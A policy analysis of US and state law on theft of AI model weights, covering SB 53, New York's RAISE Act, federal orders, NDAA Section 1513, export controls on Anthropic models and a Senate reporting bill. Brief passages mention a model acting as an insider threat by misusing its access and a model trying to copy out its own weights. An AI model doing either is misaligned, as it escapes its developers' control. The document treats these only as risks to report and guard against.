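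SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. Weak security is not a violation if it matches the company's framework, so an employee worried about theft might have to rely on the danger ground instead. Other employees keep their general right under California labor law to report legal violations.

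SB 53 covers a danger arising from a "foreseeable and material risk", which can exist before any harm occurs. A comparison table in the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* therefore overstates the problem by marking employees as unprotected until harm occurs. The article is right that SB 53 covers fewer people than the vetoed bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the newspaper that companies had worried that insiders would reveal proprietary information, and that the sponsors took their concerns about trade secrets seriously.

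### Is describing security enough?

Critics say that SB 53 mostly makes companies write down what they already do. Anthropic, which supported the bill, made a similar point in its favour, writing in a letter quoted by the Assembly committee that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches, and contrasted the requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

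Defenders answer that making a voluntary practice a legal duty changes incentives. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could push companies to scale back their safety and disclosure programs. Woodside called transparency an "evidence-generating policy" that would help lawmakers target later rules, since no one yet knows which harms will matter most.

The defence is only partly convincing for weights. A company that promises background checks for everyone with access to its weights, and then skips them, has broken the law, whereas breaking the July 2023 commitments was not illegal. But SB 53 also lets a developer make material changes to its framework, including that promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The evidence that Woodside's argument most depends on will also be the scarcest, because developers can redact their security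 practices and need not report thefts that cause no injury.

### New York and the federal threat to state laws

New York's legislature treated theft differently in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version passed in 2025 required companies to report an incident within 72 hours if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The Public Press lists the theft or escape of a model among the events covered, so the company would probably have had to report the engineer's theft, as under SB 1047. State officials could also have read most redacted passages, and repeat violations carried fines of up to $30 million.

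Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes. Her draft amendment would have replaced the whole bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to City & State New York, as quoted by the Public Press. The newspaper reports that the bill's sponsors resisted and kept its stronger accountability and liability provisions, but not what happened to the reporting rule for stolen weights. If Hochul's wording replaced that rule, New York has the same gap as California.

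On December 11, 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that directs the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws and threatens to withhold broadband funding from states that keep them. SB 53 remains in force because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress has so far only considered bills that would preempt it.

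## What does the AI Action Plan ask for, and what has the federal government done since?

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, six months after it revoked Executive Order 14110. The plan makes one recommendation on theft from AI developers, in a short passage headed "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations". According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and "other appropriate members" of the intelligence community should work with leading American developers to help them protect their innovations from risks including "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others".

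The passage mentions insiders, which the revoked order never did. It does not name foreign states, but it gives intelligence agencies a role, which could help companies find employees whom a foreign state has recruited. It also lists "talent" among the things at risk. It does not mention model weights, but "AI innovations" is broad enough to include them, along with chip and software secrets like those Linwei Ding took from Google.

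The recommendation assigns a task to agencies but places no duty on developers. A company can turn down the help, and the recommendation does not require it to disclose how it guards its weights, which Executive Order 14110 did require. The recommendation sets no deadline, provides no money and does not specify what help the agencies should offer.

### Government data centers and open-weight models

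The plan sets stricter security goals for the government's own computers. Data centers that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies should be able to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's description of the attackers at its highest security level. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST are to work with industry to write technical standards for these centers.

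Such standards would protect the copy of a model inside a government center. Unless developers adopted them too, a foreign intelligence service could try to steal a less protected copy from the developer's own servers or a cloud provider's.

One infrastructure recommendation does extend to commercial sites. The plan calls for the energy and telecommunications systems that support AI development to be free of hardware and software from foreign adversaries. That would make it harder to reach the weights through a compromised supplier, but it would not address theft by insiders.

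The plan also encourages developers to publish weights. It describes open-weight models as valuable for start-ups, research and American influence abroad, and it leaves the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer". In 2024 NTIA advised the government to watch for evidence that might justify restricting these models. The plan assigns NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

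### How policy groups received the plan

In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2025) praised the plan's emphasis on physical security and cybersecurity at frontier laboratories. Bullock cited Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument in "Situational Awareness" that these laboratories are not equipped to stop China or other rivals from stealing their weights and algorithmic secrets. Bullock called fixing this "a crucial national security imperative", but said the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did.

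The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump’s AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025) also supported the plan's attention to model theft. But it argued that private laboratories need the same protection the plan promises to government data centers, because most laboratories are unprepared for attacks by the most capable states. The institute had brought companies together to work toward RAND's highest security level, SL5, and the group had drafted an initial standard. The statement also raised the possibility that a model could itself be an insider threat by misusing its access to a company's systems.

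The institute saw a tension between protecting American AI and promoting open-weight models. It argued that companies undermine the effort to keep American AI capabilities from China if they freely share increasingly powerful models with Chinese laboratories and military bodies. The harm depends on which models companies publish. A developer that publishes an older model and guards its best one gives away much less than it would lose if the best one were stolen.

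*Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, criticizes the plan more generally, saying that its key proposals "are just that — proposals" and that they rely on tools the federal government already has. This criticism applies equally to the plan's passage on theft.

### Section 1513 and defense contracts

Congress has since passed a law that could require some developers to protect their weights. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI systems that the department acquires. The definition of what the framework must protect explicitly includes model weights, as well as source code, data and the methods used to build a system (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025).

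The section directs the department to make the framework a contract requirement by amending its procurement rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or by taking similar action. The requirement would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts the covered AI under an agreement with the department, which could include a cloud provider holding another company's weights.

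Section 1513 would impose no duty on a developer that does no business with the Pentagon. For contractors, it covers only systems the Pentagon has acquired, so it would probably not cover a newer model still in training, even though that may be the model a foreign intelligence service most wants.

Section 1513 could be demanding for the models it does cover. The framework must prioritize the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for intelligence, weapons and classified work. The Secretary must also weigh the downsides of slowing AI development, which gives companies an argument for weaker rules.

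The section requires the framework to cover insider threats, but that clause concerns risks "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense" and does not mention a contractor's engineers. A separate item on the theft of AI systems could still cover them, and the framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security, so the Pentagon could require background checks or access limits at a developer.

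Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. It required the Pentagon to give the congressional defense committees a status update by June 16, 2026, but not to publish it. It is unclear whether the framework exists yet.

Section 6601 of the same act tells the director of the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The guidance could help developers that don't sell to the Pentagon, if they choose to follow it.

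### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), the announcement led to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but none of the tasks it assigns sets a security standard for developers.

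Section 3 directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers could use it to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities.

This access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" and to limits on use and disclosure. These terms are best read as conditions on the government, meant to stop a model from leaking through the officials who examine it. They do not specify how a developer should guard its own copies.

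The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems during reviews could attract attackers. The risk would be smaller if officials tested models on the developers' own servers, since the government would then hold no copy of the weights. The order does not specify how officials would access the models.

Section 3 also disclaims any power to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and a developer can stay out of the framework.

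Another section directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This would include an outsider who used an AI agent to steal weights, but not normally an engineer who copied files without breaking in.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump issued three days later, comes closer to the Action Plan's recommendation. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. The service suggests that this could mean sharing information, joint testing and technical support, which would still help developers without imposing any duty on them.

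### Export licenses for Anthropic's models

On June 12, ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department used export law to require a license for two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A letter from five senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) describes the events. The department told Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. On June 26 the department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls.

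The department said it was concerned about use of the models, and it did not allege that anyone had stolen weights. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy them. The senators wrote that the concern was later described as "a narrow jailbreak finding" (a jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards).

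Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this rule does not fit ordinary customers, who send prompts and receive answers without seeing the weights. The essay treats employees who work directly with the weights differently, because giving someone the weights probably does release the technology.

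If that is right, the department has a stronger legal basis for requiring licenses for foreign employees who handle weights than for requiring them for foreign customers. But such a rule would be a crude defence against insiders. It would exclude many trustworthy engineers because of their nationality, yet require no license for US citizens and permanent residents, whom foreign intelligence services can also recruit. It also would not make companies watch for unusual copying.

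Four House members sent a letter asking whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice procedures for controlling an emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

The June controls applied only to named models from one company, unlike the general control on weights in the rescinded January 2025 export rule.

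### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The administration finalized the voluntary framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports some of the framework's terms. Companies can submit closed models for government review under agreed security terms. The framework also states that it does not restrict open-weight models after release. It is not publicly known whether the framework covers how developers protect their own weights, and the executive order did not require it to.

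The Center for American Progress argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It points to the June controls on Anthropic, and to OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It says these steps together amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorized. If so, officials could also press a developer to improve its security before a release, but outsiders could not check whether officials had done so.

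On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls are meant to monitor what models can do, including whether they hack into other systems. The article does not list theft of weights among the risks, though the July 2023 commitments included a separate promise on it.

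The accord's outside audits could still be useful if companies chose to include weight security in them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement.

### A Senate bill on reporting theft

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would require some developers to report stolen weights to the federal government. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it as S. 4656 on June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Most of the bill concerns how the military uses AI, but Section 5 would add a reporting clause to the contracts of companies that supply the Defense Department with frontier models, as designated by the Secretary of Defense.

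A contractor would have to report the theft or exfiltration of model weights, or unauthorized access to them, within 72 hours of discovering it. The duty would also cover a model's attempt to copy out its own weights, and credible evidence of an attempted theft or of a serious weakness that could allow one. Unlike under SB 53, the contractor would have to report even if nobody had been hurt.

The bill treats foreign espionage as a separate kind of incident. Contractors would have to report any attempt, even a failed one, by a foreign adversary or someone acting for one to obtain sensitive information or intellectual property related to AI. This includes attempts through "insider threats, compromised personnel, covert affiliations, or other deceptive means", such as a foreign state recruiting an employee or placing its own candidate. A company may notice an employee copying files without learning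 who is behind it, but the separate duty to report weight theft would still apply.

Suppose again that an engineer gives a model's weights to a foreign intelligence service. If the developer supplied the Pentagon with a frontier model, it would have to report the theft even if the stolen model was not the one it supplied. The reporting clause covers any model the contractor develops, trains, hosts or provides, so it is broader than section 1513, which covers only systems the Pentagon acquires. A developer without such a contract would still have no duty to tell the federal government.

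The contractor would have to report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering how the theft happened, as far as it knew, and what it had done in response. The Secretary would pass the report to offices including US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, and would notify the Armed Services Committees of both chambers within seven days. The FBI, which investigates economic espionage, is not on the list of recipients, but the Secretary could add other agencies.

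Section 5 sets no minimum level of security. The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.
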